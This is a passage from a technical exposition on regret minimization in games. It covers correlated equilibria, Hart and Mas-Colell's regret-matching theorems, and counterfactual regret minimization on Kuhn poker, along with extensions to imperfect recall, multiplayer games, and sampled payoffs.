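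If rules need not be uncoupled, convergence is easy to arrange by having every player move in a straight line towards a chosen equilibrium, but this requires finding the equilibrium first. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that this obstacle is general. If some rule converged to Nash equilibrium in every game and each of its steps were quick to compute, then, they conjecture, there would also be a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists. The paper proves the conjecture for particular families of rules and leaves the general case open.

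### Correlated equilibria and conditional regret

Robert Aumann introduced a stricter notion than the coarse one in 1974. In a *correlated equilibrium*, each player hears the mediator's recommendation and still can't gain by disobeying. Formally, let ψ(s) be the probability of the combination s. For every player and every pair of actions j and k,

the sum of ψ(s) · [utility of k − utility of j], over all combinations s in which the player's action is j, is at most 0,

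where the other players' actions are as in s. If the sum can be as large as ε, the distribution is a *correlated ε-equilibrium*. The sum is exactly the player's average conditional regret for not replacing j with k, when ψ is the joint record. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that the joint record approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if every positive average conditional regret tends to zero. The record may keep moving within or near the set without settling at one point.

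Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent. In other correlated equilibria they are dependent, as with the traffic light in chicken, where each driver goes half of the time while the other stops. Sorin gives a three-by-three game in which both players earn 0 if they choose the same action, and otherwise one earns 5 and the other 4. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players mix evenly and earn 3 on average. If a mediator instead recommends the six combinations of different actions with equal probability, the result is a correlated equilibrium in which each player earns 4.5 on average.

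The conditions are linear inequalities in ψ, so the correlated equilibria form a convex set, and a linear program can find one. The program has one variable for each combination of actions, or 3^100 variables for a hundred players with three actions each. Learning avoids a program of this size because each player tracks only their own regrets.

Having no external regret doesn't guarantee a correlated equilibrium. In Sorin's rock-paper-scissors distribution, every external regret is zero, yet the conditional regret for not replacing rock with paper is 1/3. According to *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021), ordinary algorithms such as Hedge don't guarantee convergence to correlated equilibria. A player with no conditional regret does, however, have no external regret, because the external regret for an action k is the sum, over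 all other actions j, of the conditional regrets for not replacing j with k.

### Blackwell's strategy for conditional regrets

In Hart and Mas-Colell's Theorem A, the vector payoff consists of a player's n(n − 1) conditional regrets. In round t, the entry for the pair (j, k) is

x_t(j) · [u_t(k) − u_t(j)],

where x_t(j) is the probability of j and u_t(j) its utility.

Let q(j, k) be the positive part of the cumulative conditional regret for (j, k). Since the target is again the nonpositive orthant, Blackwell's condition requires a strategy x for which the products of q(j, k) and the next payoff's entries add up to at most 0 for every utility vector u:

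Σ q(j, k) · x(j) · [u(k) − u(j)] ≤ 0, summed over all pairs j ≠ k.

Each utility u(j) appears in several terms. Collecting them gives u(j) the coefficient

Σ_k x(k) q(k, j) − x(j) Σ_k q(j, k).

The coefficients of all the actions add up to zero, so if any of them is nonzero, one is positive and the opponent can choose a utility vector that makes the total positive. The player must therefore make all of them zero:

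Σ_k x(k) q(k, j) = x(j) Σ_k q(j, k) for every action j.

If someone moves at random among the actions, leaving j for k at a rate proportional to q(j, k), then the left side of each equation is the flow into j and the right side is the flow out of it. The strategy x must balance the two at every action, so it is a *stationary distribution* of the random movement. Every such process with finitely many states has at least one.

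For example, suppose that a rock-paper-scissors player's only positive conditional regrets are 2 for not replacing rock with paper, 1 for not replacing paper with scissors, and 1 for not replacing scissors with rock. Balance requires 2x(rock) = x(paper) = x(scissors), so the player chooses rock with probability 1/5 and paper and scissors with probability 2/5 each. Rock gets the least probability because the regret for not replacing it is the largest.

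Blackwell's condition holds with equality, as it does for regret matching, so the squared length of the positive part grows by at most the squared length of each new payoff. For each action j, the payoff has n − 1 entries, none larger in size than x(j)L. Their squares add up to at most x(j)²(n − 1)L², and the squares of the probabilities x(j) sum to at most 1. The squared length of the payoff is therefore at most (n − 1)L², the same limit as for external regret, and after T rounds no average conditional regret exceeds

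L√((n − 1)/T).

In *More Efficient Internal-Regret-Minimizing Algorithms*, Greenwald, Li and Schudy obtain the same bound for rewards between 0 and 1. In rock-paper-scissors, 80,000 rounds again suffice for 0.01. When players draw their actions at random, Hart and Mas-Colell find that the expected regrets are still of order 1/√T, and that the regrets themselves tend to zero with probability one.

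The guarantee in Theorem A holds for a single player against any opponents, provided that they don't see the player's draw before acting. If every player uses the strategy, the joint record approaches the set of correlated equilibria. However, solving the equations by the usual method takes on the order of n³ operations per round.

### A simpler rule that starts from the last action

The Main Theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell's 2000 paper concerns the procedure that first bore the name "regret-matching", which needs no equations. Suppose that the player's last action was j. In the next round, the player switches to another action k with probability

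(average conditional regret for (j, k), or 0 if it is negative) / μ,

and otherwise plays j again. The number μ is fixed in advance and must be larger than (n − 1)L, which guarantees a positive probability of staying. In rock-paper-scissors, μ = 5 is large enough. If the last action was rock, and the average regrets for not having replaced it are 0.3 for paper and 0.1 for scissors, the player switches to paper with probability 0.06, switches to scissors with probability 0.02 and stays with rock with probability 0.92. The rule needs only one row of the regret table at a time, so the work per round is of order n. Unlike regret matching, it requires the player to know a bound on the utility range.

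The Main Theorem states that if every player follows this rule, the joint record approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. Play itself need not settle. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) simulates matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. It finds that the long-run record converges, while the average over a moving window of 200 rounds spends long stretches away from equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell also observe that the record either converges to a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises or leaves the set of correlated equilibria infinitely often, because if it stayed in the set from some round on, no regret would be positive and no player would switch again.

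The rule can break Blackwell's condition even with two actions, j and k. Suppose the player last played j, and the only positive average regret is r, for not replacing j with k. Balance requires the player to play k with certainty, but the rule gives k only probability r/μ. The player therefore usually repeats j, and the regret grows if k earns more than j. The term in Blackwell's recursion that his strategy keeps at or below zero can now be positive in every round. Because that term carries a factor of t, such terms could add up to order T² over T rounds. The proof divides by T² to get the squared distance, which would leave a constant that doesn't shrink as T grows.

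### The proof with blocks of rounds

Hart and Mas-Colell's proof shows that the harmful term becomes small when one looks several rounds ahead. Let Π be the matrix of switching probabilities after round t, so that Π(j, k) is the probability of moving from j to k. If the player's strategy in some later round is p, the harmful term is proportional to

(pΠ − p) · u,

where pΠ is the strategy that results from p after one more move with the same probabilities. A stationary distribution has pΠ = p, which is why the term vanishes in Theorem A. Under the simpler rule, if the probabilities stayed fixed, the player's strategy w rounds after t would be the row of Π^w that belongs to the last action. The term would then depend on Π^(w+1) − Π^w, the difference between making w + 1 moves and making w.

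The proof treats a block of v rounds, from t + 1 to t + v, as a single step and proceeds as follows:

1. The average regrets after round t can change by at most order w/t over the next w rounds, and the switching probabilities change equally slowly. Replacing the real process with one whose probabilities stay frozen at their values after round t introduces an error of order w²/t.
2. In the frozen process, the players move independently of each other. The other players' actions then determine the utility vector without depending on the player's own moves, and the harmful term reduces to Π^(w+1) − Π^w, weighted by utilities.
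3. This difference is at most of order 1/√w, because the player has a positive probability of staying put.
4. Adding up the block, the squared distance to the orthant, multiplied by the square of the number of rounds so far, grows by at most order v³ + t√v.

The third step replaces Blackwell's condition. Let β be a positive lower bound on the probability of staying. Each round is then equivalent to tossing a biased coin, after which the player does nothing with probability β and otherwise makes a move. The number of moves after w rounds has a spread of order √w. One extra round raises this number by less than one on average, which hardly changes its distribution when w is large. If β is 1/2, the number of moves has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 after 100 rounds, and a mean of 50.5 after 101. The player's position therefore has nearly the same distribution after 100 rounds as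 after 101, even if the process is still far from its stationary distribution.

Longer blocks make the difference in the third step smaller on average, but the frozen probabilities less accurate. Hart and Mas-Colell balance these effects by starting the m-th block near round m^(5/3), so its length is of order m^(2/3). Near round 100,000, a block is about 170 rounds long. Both v³ and t√v are then of order m², so their total over m blocks is of order m³. Dividing by the square of the number of rounds, which is of order m^(10/3), gives a squared distance of order m^(−1/3). A law of large numbers for dependent random variables extends the result from expected regrets to actual ones.

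Since m is of order t^(3/5), the distance itself is of order t^(−1/10). Greenwald and colleagues report a rate of √n · t^(−1/10) for the rule, which is of the same order in t. Halving this bound takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for a bound of order 1/√t.

### What the other players may do

Theorem A holds against any opponents, but the Main Theorem requires every player to follow the rule. The second step of the proof fails if the other players respond to the player's latest action, because an opponent who sees that action knows what the player will probably do next.

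In matching pennies, an opponent who reacts to the player's last action can keep the regrets from vanishing. Suppose that the player earns 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, that μ = 4, and that the opponent always plays the opposite of the player's last action. The player then loses after staying and wins after switching. By symmetry, the two average conditional regrets settle at the same value r, so the player switches with probability r/4 and earns −1 + r/2 per round on average. Always playing heads would earn 0 on average, because the opponent plays each side equally often, so the average external regret for heads is 1 − r/2. With two actions, this equals the conditional regret for not replacing tails with heads, which is r. Solving r = 1 − r/2 gives r = 2/3, so the player loses 2/3 per round on average in a game whose value is 0.

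A player's regrets can tend to zero even if nobody else follows the rule, provided that the effect of any one of the player's actions on the others' later play shrinks over time. Cahn (2004) shows in *General procedures leading to correlated equilibria* that it is enough if changing the player's action in round t alters the probabilities of the others' actions w rounds later by at most f(w)/g(t), for some function f and some function g that grows without limit. Players who follow the rule satisfy this condition, because a single round changes an average regret by order 1/t. So does an opponent whose actions don't depend on the player's. The opponent in matching pennies violates it, because changing one of the player's actions changes the opponent's next move with certainty, however late in the game. Cahn's proof keeps the structure of the original but has a larger error in the first step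 and uses shorter blocks to compensate.

Another remedy, suggested by Young, is to multiply the player's last mixed strategy, instead of the last action, by the matrix of switching probabilities. An opponent who sees the drawn action then learns nothing about the next draw. Greenwald and colleagues prove that a close variant has no conditional regret against any opponent, including one who adapts to the player's actions. They show that a small change to their argument covers Young's version. They also show that a player can keep the equations of Theorem A but spread the work of solving them over p rounds, using the latest finished solution in the meantime. This multiplies the regret bound by √(4p − 3).

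| Next strategy | Work per round | Bound on average regret after t rounds | Opponents | Equilibrium if all players use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to external regrets (regret matching) | order n | order √(n/t) | any | coarse correlated |
| Stationary distribution of conditional regrets (Theorem A) | order n³ | order √(n/t) | any | correlated |
| One move from the last action (Main Theorem) | order n | order √n · t^(−1/10) | mild | correlated |
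| One move from the last mixed strategy (Young) | order n² | order √n · t^(−1/10) | any | correlated |

### Why players must sometimes stay put

Convergence can fail without the positive probability of staying. Hart and Mas-Colell consider a version of the rule in which a player switches whenever some alternative has a positive regret. Suppose two such players play the two-by-two coordination game, where they earn something only if their choices match, and in round 1 the first chooses A and the second chooses B. Each regrets not having made the other choice, so both switch, and in round 2 they play B and A. Each now regrets the new choice, so both switch back, and they continue this way without ever matching.

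The joint record gives probability 1/2 to each of the two mismatches. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play A knows that the other will play B and would gain by switching to B. The third step of the proof fails because the matrix Π swaps the two actions with certainty. An even number of moves leaves a player in place and an odd number moves them to the other action, so the difference between the distributions after w and w + 1 moves never shrinks.

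With the original rule and μ = 2, each player switches after round 1 with probability 1/2. Exactly one of them therefore switches with probability 1/2, in which case they match in round 2. Neither player then has positive regret for the action just played, so both repeat it in every later round.

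## Sequential games and counterfactual regret

In a *sequential game* such as poker, a player makes several choices, and each can depend on the cards in hand and the bets so far. Such a game becomes a one-shot game, like rock-paper-scissors, if every player commits before play begins to a complete plan, with an action for every situation that could arise. Regret matching would then work as before, with plans as the actions, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations. A player who could face 50 situations, with two actions in each, has 2^50 plans, about 10^15, and would have to keep a regret for every one.

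*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which instead keeps one regret for each action at each decision point, or 100 numbers in this example. CFR runs regret matching separately at every decision point, and the average strategies still approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

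### Kuhn poker

Neller and Lanctot explain CFR with Kuhn poker, a small game named after Harold Kuhn. Two players each put one chip into the pot and get one card from a deck of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Player 1 passes or bets one more chip, and then player 2 has the same choice. If player 1 passes and player 2 bets, player 1 gets another turn. Passing after a bet is *folding*, and betting after a bet is *calling*.

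| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | the higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | fold | player 2 wins 1 |
| pass | bet | call | the higher card wins 2 |
| bet | fold | | player 1 wins 1 |
| bet | call | | the higher card wins 2 |

A *game tree* shows every way a game can go. In Kuhn poker, the first branching is the deal, which has six equally likely outcomes, and every later branching is a player's choice. Each point in the tree is a *state*. An *information set* is a group of states that the player about to move can't tell apart. For example, when player 1 holds the 2, they can't tell whether player 2 holds the 1 or the 3, so they must use the same mixed strategy in both states. Each player has six information sets, one for each card in each of two situations. Player 1 acts at the opening and after passing and facing a bet, and player 2 acts after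 a pass or after a bet.

A game has *perfect recall* if players never forget their own earlier actions or what they knew when they chose them. Kuhn poker has perfect recall, and so does ordinary poker if the players remember the earlier play.

### Counterfactual value

To run regret matching at an information set J, the player needs a utility vector for J in every round. Let q_t(h) be the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves that lead to state h in round t. This leaves out the player's own moves, as though the player had deliberately headed for h. The *counterfactual value* of action a at J is

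v_t(J, a) = the sum, over the states h in J, of q_t(h) · (expected utility of playing a at h, with everyone following their round-t strategies afterwards).

The vector v_t(J), with one entry per action, replaces u_t. The instantaneous regret at J is v_t(J) with x_t(J) · v_t(J) subtracted from each entry, where x_t(J) is the player's mixed strategy at J. The cumulative regret vector R_t(J) is the sum of the instantaneous regrets through round t. The largest entry of R_T(J) is the *immediate counterfactual regret*, which Zinkevich and colleagues define with an extra division by T.

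Suppose both players pass and bet with probability 1/2 everywhere in round 1. Player 1 holds a 2, has passed, and faces a bet. The opponent holds a 1 or a 3. Each of these deals has probability 1/6, and the opponent bets half the time, so q is 1/12 for each state. Folding loses 1 in both, so its counterfactual value is −1/6. Calling wins 2 against a 1 and loses 2 against a 3, so its value is 0. The even mix is worth −1/12, so the regret is 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. Player 1 therefore always calls here in round 2.

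Player 1 passed with probability 1/2, but the calculation leaves that probability out. If it were included, a player who had stopped passing with a 2 would record zero regret at this decision in every later round, and the strategy there would stop changing, however bad it was. Yet a better response to a bet may make passing worthwhile again.

### From local regrets to the total

The player's external regret in the whole game compares the strategies actually used with the best complete plan in hindsight. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that

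external regret ≤ the sum, over the player's information sets J, of the largest entry of R_T(J), or 0 if that entry is negative.

A short argument gives an exact formula from which this follows. Take any fixed strategy x̂ to compare with, and change x_t into x̂ one information set at a time, starting with the earliest decisions in the game. When the change gets to J, the player already follows x̂ at every decision before J and still follows x_t at every decision after it. Changing the strategy at J then alters the player's expected utility by

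p̂(J) · (x̂(J) · v_t(J) − x_t(J) · v_t(J)),

where p̂(J) is the probability that the player makes the moves leading to J under x̂. The counterfactual value already contains the moves of chance and the opponent, and it assumes that the player continues with x_t. The bracket is the product of x̂(J) with the instantaneous regret at J. Adding up over all information sets and rounds gives

regret against x̂ = the sum over J of p̂(J) · (x̂(J) · R_T(J)).

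The inequality follows because no probability p̂(J) exceeds 1, and x̂(J) · R_T(J) is a weighted average of the entries of R_T(J), so it can't exceed the largest.

The table shows player 1's positive regrets after round 1 of Kuhn poker, when both players mixed evenly.

| Card | At the opening | After passing and facing a bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8, for betting | 1/12, for folding |
| 2 | 1/8, for betting | 1/12, for calling |
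| 3 | 1/8, for betting | 1/4, for calling |

The six regrets add up to 19/24, but the actual external regret is 3/8. The even mix earns 1/8 against this opponent, while always betting, a best plan in hindsight, earns 1/2. Always betting never leads to a second decision, so p̂ is 0 for the three information sets in the last column, and only the regrets at the three openings count toward the external regret.

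### Why each decision can run on its own

The utility vectors at one information set depend on what the player does at others. With a 2 in round 1, opening with a pass is worth −1/4, because the player then folds to half of the bets. It would be worth 0 if the player always called and −1/2 if the player always folded. As regret matching changes the response to a bet, it also changes the utilities at the opening, and neither settles before the other.

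Blackwell's guarantee holds for any sequence of utility vectors within a fixed range, whereas a method that relied on steady or random utilities could fail here. In the proof for one information set, the player's choices at other information sets count as part of the opponent's move. Regret matching therefore keeps the regret small at every information set at once, without coordination between them.

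The range is also under control. The probabilities q_t(h) of the states in J add up to the chance that play reaches J when the player heads for it, which is at most 1. The entries of v_t(J) therefore lie in an interval no longer than L, the utility range of the whole game. If |A| is the largest number of actions at any information set, regret matching keeps the largest entry of R_T(J) at or below L√(|A|T). If the player has |I| information sets, adding up these bounds and dividing by T gives

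average regret ≤ L · |I| · √|A| / √T.

The decomposition holds whatever algorithm runs at each decision. In *Regret circuits and the Counterfactual Regret Minimization (CFR) paradigm*, Farina (2021) builds CFR from arbitrary regret minimizers, one for each decision point. Hedge would work, but Zhang and colleagues report that the regret matching family is by far the most effective choice in practice.

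### The bound against an actual run

In Kuhn poker utilities run from −2 to 2, so L = 4, and each player has six information sets with two actions each. The equilibrium gap is the sum of the two players' average regrets, so it is at most

2 · 4 · 6 · √2 / √T ≈ 67.9/√T.

The bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 46 million iterations. The online chapter *CFR and Poker* lists the average strategies from a run of 5,000 iterations on the full tree. The best reply to player 2's average strategy loses 0.052 chips a hand, and the best reply to player 1's wins 0.057, so the gap is about 0.005. The run therefore reached a gap below 0.01 in about 1/9,000 of the iterations given by the bound.

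Some of the difference comes from loose estimates in the derivation. The sharper bound for regret matching has √(|A| − 1) in place of √|A|, which halves the number of iterations to 23 million. The derivation also used the full range L at every information set, as if the player were certain to reach it. A player holds any given card only a third of the time, so the range at each information set is at most 4/3. With both corrections, the gap is at most 16/√T, and 2.56 million iterations are enough.

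The same correction matters more in larger poker games. For a given sequence of bets, the probabilities of all the hands a player might hold add up to 1, so the bound depends on the number of betting sequences, not the number of hands. Zinkevich and colleagues note that it therefore does not depend on how finely a program distinguishes between hands.

For Kuhn poker, 2.56 million iterations is still about 500 times as many as the run used. The rest of the difference arises because the bound combines worst cases that don't occur together. It assumes that the regrets at every information set grow as fast as an adversary could make them in every round, and that the best plan in hindsight passes through all of those sets. In self-play, the opponent is another learner whose strategy changes less and less, and many regrets stop growing.

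In large games the general bound is too loose to predict CFR's actual regret. Zinkevich and colleagues ran CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. They merged similar hands, which left about 1.65 trillion game states and 57 million information sets, a hundred times more states than anyone had handled before. After 2 billion iterations, each of which sampled a single deal, the strategy lost at most 0.0022 small bets per hand against a perfect opponent within the merged game, compared with 0.75 for a player who always folds. Even if every iteration had covered the whole tree, the general bound would have guaranteed only an average regret of at most about 50,000 small bets per hand, although a player can lose no more than 24. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy-CFR*, also observe that measured regret is much lower than the 2007 bound, and conclude that the performance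 of CFR is not fully understood.

### Averaging the strategies

As in one-shot games, the guarantee is about the average strategies. Neller and Lanctot call this the most misunderstood point about CFR, since the final strategies need not be close to equilibrium. The average also needs the right weights. Let p_t(J) be the probability that the player makes the moves leading to J in round t. The average strategy at J is

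x̄(J, a) = [the sum over t of p_t(J) · x_t(J, a)] / [the sum over t of p_t(J)].

The regrets at J use everyone's probabilities except the player's own, and the average uses only the player's own.

Suppose player 1 holds a 1, the lowest card, in Kuhn poker. The round 1 strategy is to pass and then fold to a bet. The round 2 strategy is to bet, and it would call a bet after passing, but it never passes. Neither strategy ever calls, but their unweighted average passes half the time and then calls half the bets, losing an extra chip on a hand that can't win. The correct weights for the decision after passing are 1 for round 1 and 0 for round 2, so the weighted average always folds there.

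Playing x̄ produces the same distribution over sequences of moves as drawing one of the T rounds at random and using that round's strategies for the whole hand. Its expected utility against any opponent is therefore the average of the expected utilities of the T rounds' strategies against that opponent, and the identity between the equilibrium gap and the two average regrets holds as it does in one-shot games.

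The average strategies in *CFR and Poker* also come close to the exact equilibria of Kuhn poker. Player 1 has an equilibrium strategy for each α between 0 and 1/3. Player 1 bets with a 1 with probability α and with a 3 with probability 3α, always checks first with a 2, and calls a bet with a 2 with probability α + 1/3. When player 2 holds a 2 and faces a bet, player 1 is three times as likely to hold a 3 as a 1, so calling loses 1 on average, the same as folding.

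In the run, player 1 bet with a 1 with probability 0.215. Taking this as an estimate of α, the formulas give probabilities of 0.645 for betting with a 3 and 0.548 for calling with a 2, and the run produced 0.668 and 0.557. In player 2's only equilibrium strategy, the probabilities of betting with a 1 after a pass and calling with a 2 after a bet are both 1/3. The run produced 0.343 and 0.336.

### Players who forget

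The exact formula for the regret relies on perfect recall because it assigns a single probability p̂(J) to each information set J. If the player remembers every earlier choice, all the states in J follow the same choices, so the player's own moves reach each of them with the same probability. If the player has forgotten an earlier choice, J may contain both a state that x̂ reaches with certainty and one that x̂ never reaches.

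Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, construct a zero-sum game in which this ruins CFR:

1. Chance picks one of four equally likely branches, which form two pairs. Player 1 learns only the pair, and either passes for a utility of 0 or continues.
2. Player 2 sees the branch. In one branch of each pair, player 2 ends the game and takes a small amount ξ from player 1. In the other, player 2 lets the game go on.
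3. Player 1, who has now forgotten the pair, chooses left or right. Either choice wins in one pair what it loses in the other.

From round 3 on, CFR has player 1 pass in both pairs. At the last decision the two pairs have equal counterfactual weight, so the regrets for left and right stay at zero and player 1 mixes evenly. Given that mix, continuing earns nothing in one branch and loses ξ in the other, so passing is better. But player 1 could pass in the first pair, continue in the second and then choose right, which wins 1 there. This would earn (1 − ξ)/4 per round, so the average regret never shrinks. Regret matching keeps the local regret small at every information set, but the sum of the local regrets does not bound the total regret here, because player 1 has to change two decisions together to improve.

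No efficient method is likely to handle every game with imperfect recall. Lanctot and colleagues cite a 1992 proof by Koller and Megiddo that it is NP-complete to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff. Programmers often want players to forget information anyway, because it saves memory. CFR stores a regret for each action at each information set, so merging information sets leaves fewer regrets to store.

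Lanctot and colleagues show that a player can forget some information without losing CFR's regret bound. In their die-roll poker, each player privately rolls a die before each of two betting rounds, and the higher total wins. A player who remembers only the total can't tell a 1 followed by a 5 from a 4 followed by a 2, but the rest of the game is the same either way. They call a game *well-formed* if its merged information sets match in three ways: the utilities and the chance probabilities are proportional, the opponent can't tell the matching histories apart, and the player's own later information is the same. The regrets in the merged sets are then proportional to each other, so keeping their sum small keeps each one small. CFR has the usual 1/√T bound on the regret measured in the full game, and in die-roll poker the bound counts only the merged information sets. Forgetting the first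 roll reduces the number of regrets from 2,610 to 860.

If the utilities match only approximately, the bound has an additional term that is proportional to the mismatch and doesn't shrink with T. In other cases the theory gives no bound, and performance can only be tested by experiment. Lanctot and colleagues tried several versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Forgetting the order of failed attempts within a turn gives a well-formed game, which used 20% less memory and did as well as the full game. Forgetting the order of successful moves saved 87%, but the regret levelled off above zero. In the dice game Bluff, remembering only the last eight bids saved 85%, with a very small increase in regret after millions of iterations.

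*Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014) extended the guarantees by bounding the loss for a wider class of merged games. When CFR was run on a very coarse merged game, the sum of the two players' regrets in the full game still fell to about 0.25, compared with a regret of 1 for always folding. The algorithm in *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) starts from merged information sets and splits one off whenever its regret exceeds the bound that regret matching should satisfy.

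### More than two players

Small regret implies an approximate Nash equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. With three players, CFR's regret bounds guarantee only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

In experiments on Leduc poker, a small game with two betting rounds, CFR has done better than theory guarantees. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that after 500 iterations, players could gain a total of 0.064 in the two-player game and 0.194 in the three-player game by best responding to the average strategies. A 2010 experiment had suggested that three-player Leduc was too hard for CFR, since a player could still gain 0.130 after 100 million iterations. But *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 runs of 10,000 iterations each, and in none of them could any player gain more than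 0.017. The 2017 and 2023 figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the sum of the players' gains and the second is the largest single gain. No theorem guarantees that CFR will do as well in other three-player games.

### One approachability problem for the whole tree

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) solves a separate approachability problem at each information set. *Extensive-Form Game Solving via Blackwell Approachability on Treeplexes* (Chakrabarti, Grand-Clément and Kroer, 2024) instead applies Blackwell's theorem to a single problem covering the player's complete strategy.

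The *sequence form* represents a player's strategy as a vector with an entry for each action at each information set. Each entry is the product of the player's own probabilities for that action and for all the player's earlier actions leading to it. If a player holding a 2 passes with probability 0.8 and then calls a bet with probability 0.5, the entry for passing is 0.8 and the entry for calling is 0.4. The vector begins with an extra entry that is always 1, so player 1's strategy in Kuhn poker has 13 entries. Under perfect recall, these vectors form a *polytope*, a bounded region with flat sides, called a *treeplex*. Expected utility is linear in the vector, as it is for mixed strategies in a one-shot game.

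Regret matching subtracts the expected utility x_t · u_t from every entry of u_t. In sequence form, subtracting it from the first entry is enough, because the first entry of every strategy is 1. If f_t is the result, x̂ · f_t = x̂ · u_t − x_t · u_t for every fixed strategy x̂, which is the regret for not playing x̂ in round t. The target is therefore the set of vectors z with x̂ · z ≤ 0 for every x̂ in the treeplex.

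The vector from the nearest point of this target to the average payoff is always a multiple of some strategy in the treeplex. The player divides the vector by its first entry to get that strategy and plays it, which makes the next payoff perpendicular to the vector, as in regret matching. With a single decision point, the treeplex is the set of mixed strategies, each with an extra 1 in front.

This approach gives a guarantee for the whole game without adding up local bounds. Like regret matching, it needs no tuning. Chakrabarti and colleagues also smooth one of their algorithms so that consecutive strategies stay close, and prove that its average strategies converge at a rate of 1/T, the first such result for an algorithm based on Blackwell approachability in sequential games. But the smoothed version requires a step size, and in their experiments it was slower than the unsmoothed one.

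Computing the nearest point is harder because replacing positive entries with zeros is no longer enough. The entries for different information sets depend on each other, so the calculation has to involve the whole tree. The method also loses an advantage of CFR, which runs regret matching separately at each information set and so would play identically if only the utilities at one information set were multiplied by 1,000. This helps in large games, where counterfactual values late in the game are often tiny compared with those at the start, because regret matching depends on their proportions rather than their size. A method that treats the strategy as one vector is unaffected only if all the utilities change by the same factor.

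Chakrabarti and colleagues suspect that this explains part of CFR's practical strength. When they compared average strategies across benchmark games, a variant of CFR that predicts the next utility vector before choosing a strategy outperformed every other algorithm they tried, including their own best one.

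## Sampled, estimated and approximate regrets

The bounds for regret matching assume that the player earns the expected utility x_t · u_t in each round, learns what every action would have earned, and adds up the regrets exactly. In practice, a player draws one action and may see only its payoff. A program for a game as large as poker can't visit the whole game tree in every round or store a regret for every decision. Random errors that average to zero given the past do little harm, but persistent errors can keep the average regret from going to zero.

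### Drawing an action

Suppose the player draws action a_t from x_t and earns u_t(a_t). The *realized regret* for action k is the sum of u_t(k) − u_t(a_t) over all rounds. It exceeds the corresponding entry of R_T by

(x_1 · u_1 − u_1(a_1)) + … + (x_T · u_T − u_T(a_T)),

which measures the player's bad luck and is the same for every k. If the opponent chooses u_t without knowing a_t, each term averages to zero given everything that happened earlier. The running total is then a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next change is always zero. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a process can drift when each change lies in an interval of length L. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total is at most L√(T ln(1/δ)/2), so the realized external regret is at most

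L√((n − 1)T) + L√(T ln(1/δ)/2).

In rock-paper-scissors, the first term falls to 0.01 per round after 80,000 rounds. The second term adds 0.011 per round if the bound may fail with probability 1%, and 0.019 if it may fail with probability one in a million.

The opponent may know the player's algorithm, the current strategy x_t and all earlier draws, but not the current draw. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) likewise proves a regret bound for CFR with estimated losses against any opponents whose strategies depend only on the past. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who sees the current draw can win every round, leaving the player with a total of −T after T rounds. The utilities of the three actions sum to zero in each round, so at least one fixed action would have earned 0 or more in total, and the realized regret is at least T.

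Blackwell's recursion holds for every sequence of utility vectors, so the entries of R_T still obey the usual bound in this case. But x_t · u_t is no longer the player's expected payoff, because u_t now depends on the draw.

Neller and Lanctot's player also uses the drawn actions to update the regrets, so the update is orthogonal to the positive part of the regret vector only on average over the draw. The expected squared length of that positive part still grows by at most (n − 1)L² per round, and the expected external regret is at most L√((n − 1)T), as before.

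For a single run, Markov's inequality implies that the regret is at most L√((n − 1)T/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is poor for small δ. When δ is one in a million, the factor √(1/δ) is 1,000, while √(ln(1/δ)) is about 3.7.

### Seeing only one's own payoff

A player who sees only the payoff of the drawn action can estimate the full utility vector. The estimate for the drawn action is its payoff divided by the probability of drawing it, and the estimate for every other action is 0. An action with probability 0.05 and utility 2 gets an estimate of 40 in one round out of 20 and 0 in the others, which averages to 2.

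The estimates are correct on average, but their range is much larger, by a factor of 20 for an action with probability 0.05. Regret matching makes this worse, because it gives probability zero to any action without positive regret. The player then never sees that action's payoff, and the estimate of that payoff stays at 0 even if the action becomes the best one.

The player can prevent this by *exploring*, which means choosing uniformly at random with a small probability e and following regret matching otherwise. Every action then has probability at least e/n. If utilities run from 0 to L, no estimate exceeds nL/e. The estimated regret vector is still at a right angle to the positive part of the estimated cumulative regrets, provided that the player computes the regrets of the regret-matching strategy and not of the mixture with exploration. Its expected squared length, however, can be about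 n²L²/e instead of (n − 1)L². Exploration also costs up to eL per round. For small e, the expected average regret against any one action is therefore at most about

nL/√(eT) + eL.

The best e is of order (n²/T)^(1/3), which gives a bound of 2L(n²/T)^(1/3). In rock-paper-scissors, this bound falls to 0.01 after 576 million rounds, compared with 80,000 when the player sees every utility. Algorithms based on Hedge keep a rate of order 1/√T when the player sees only the payoff of the action played. Their analysis multiplies each squared estimate by the action's probability, which cancels one of the two divisions by that probability.

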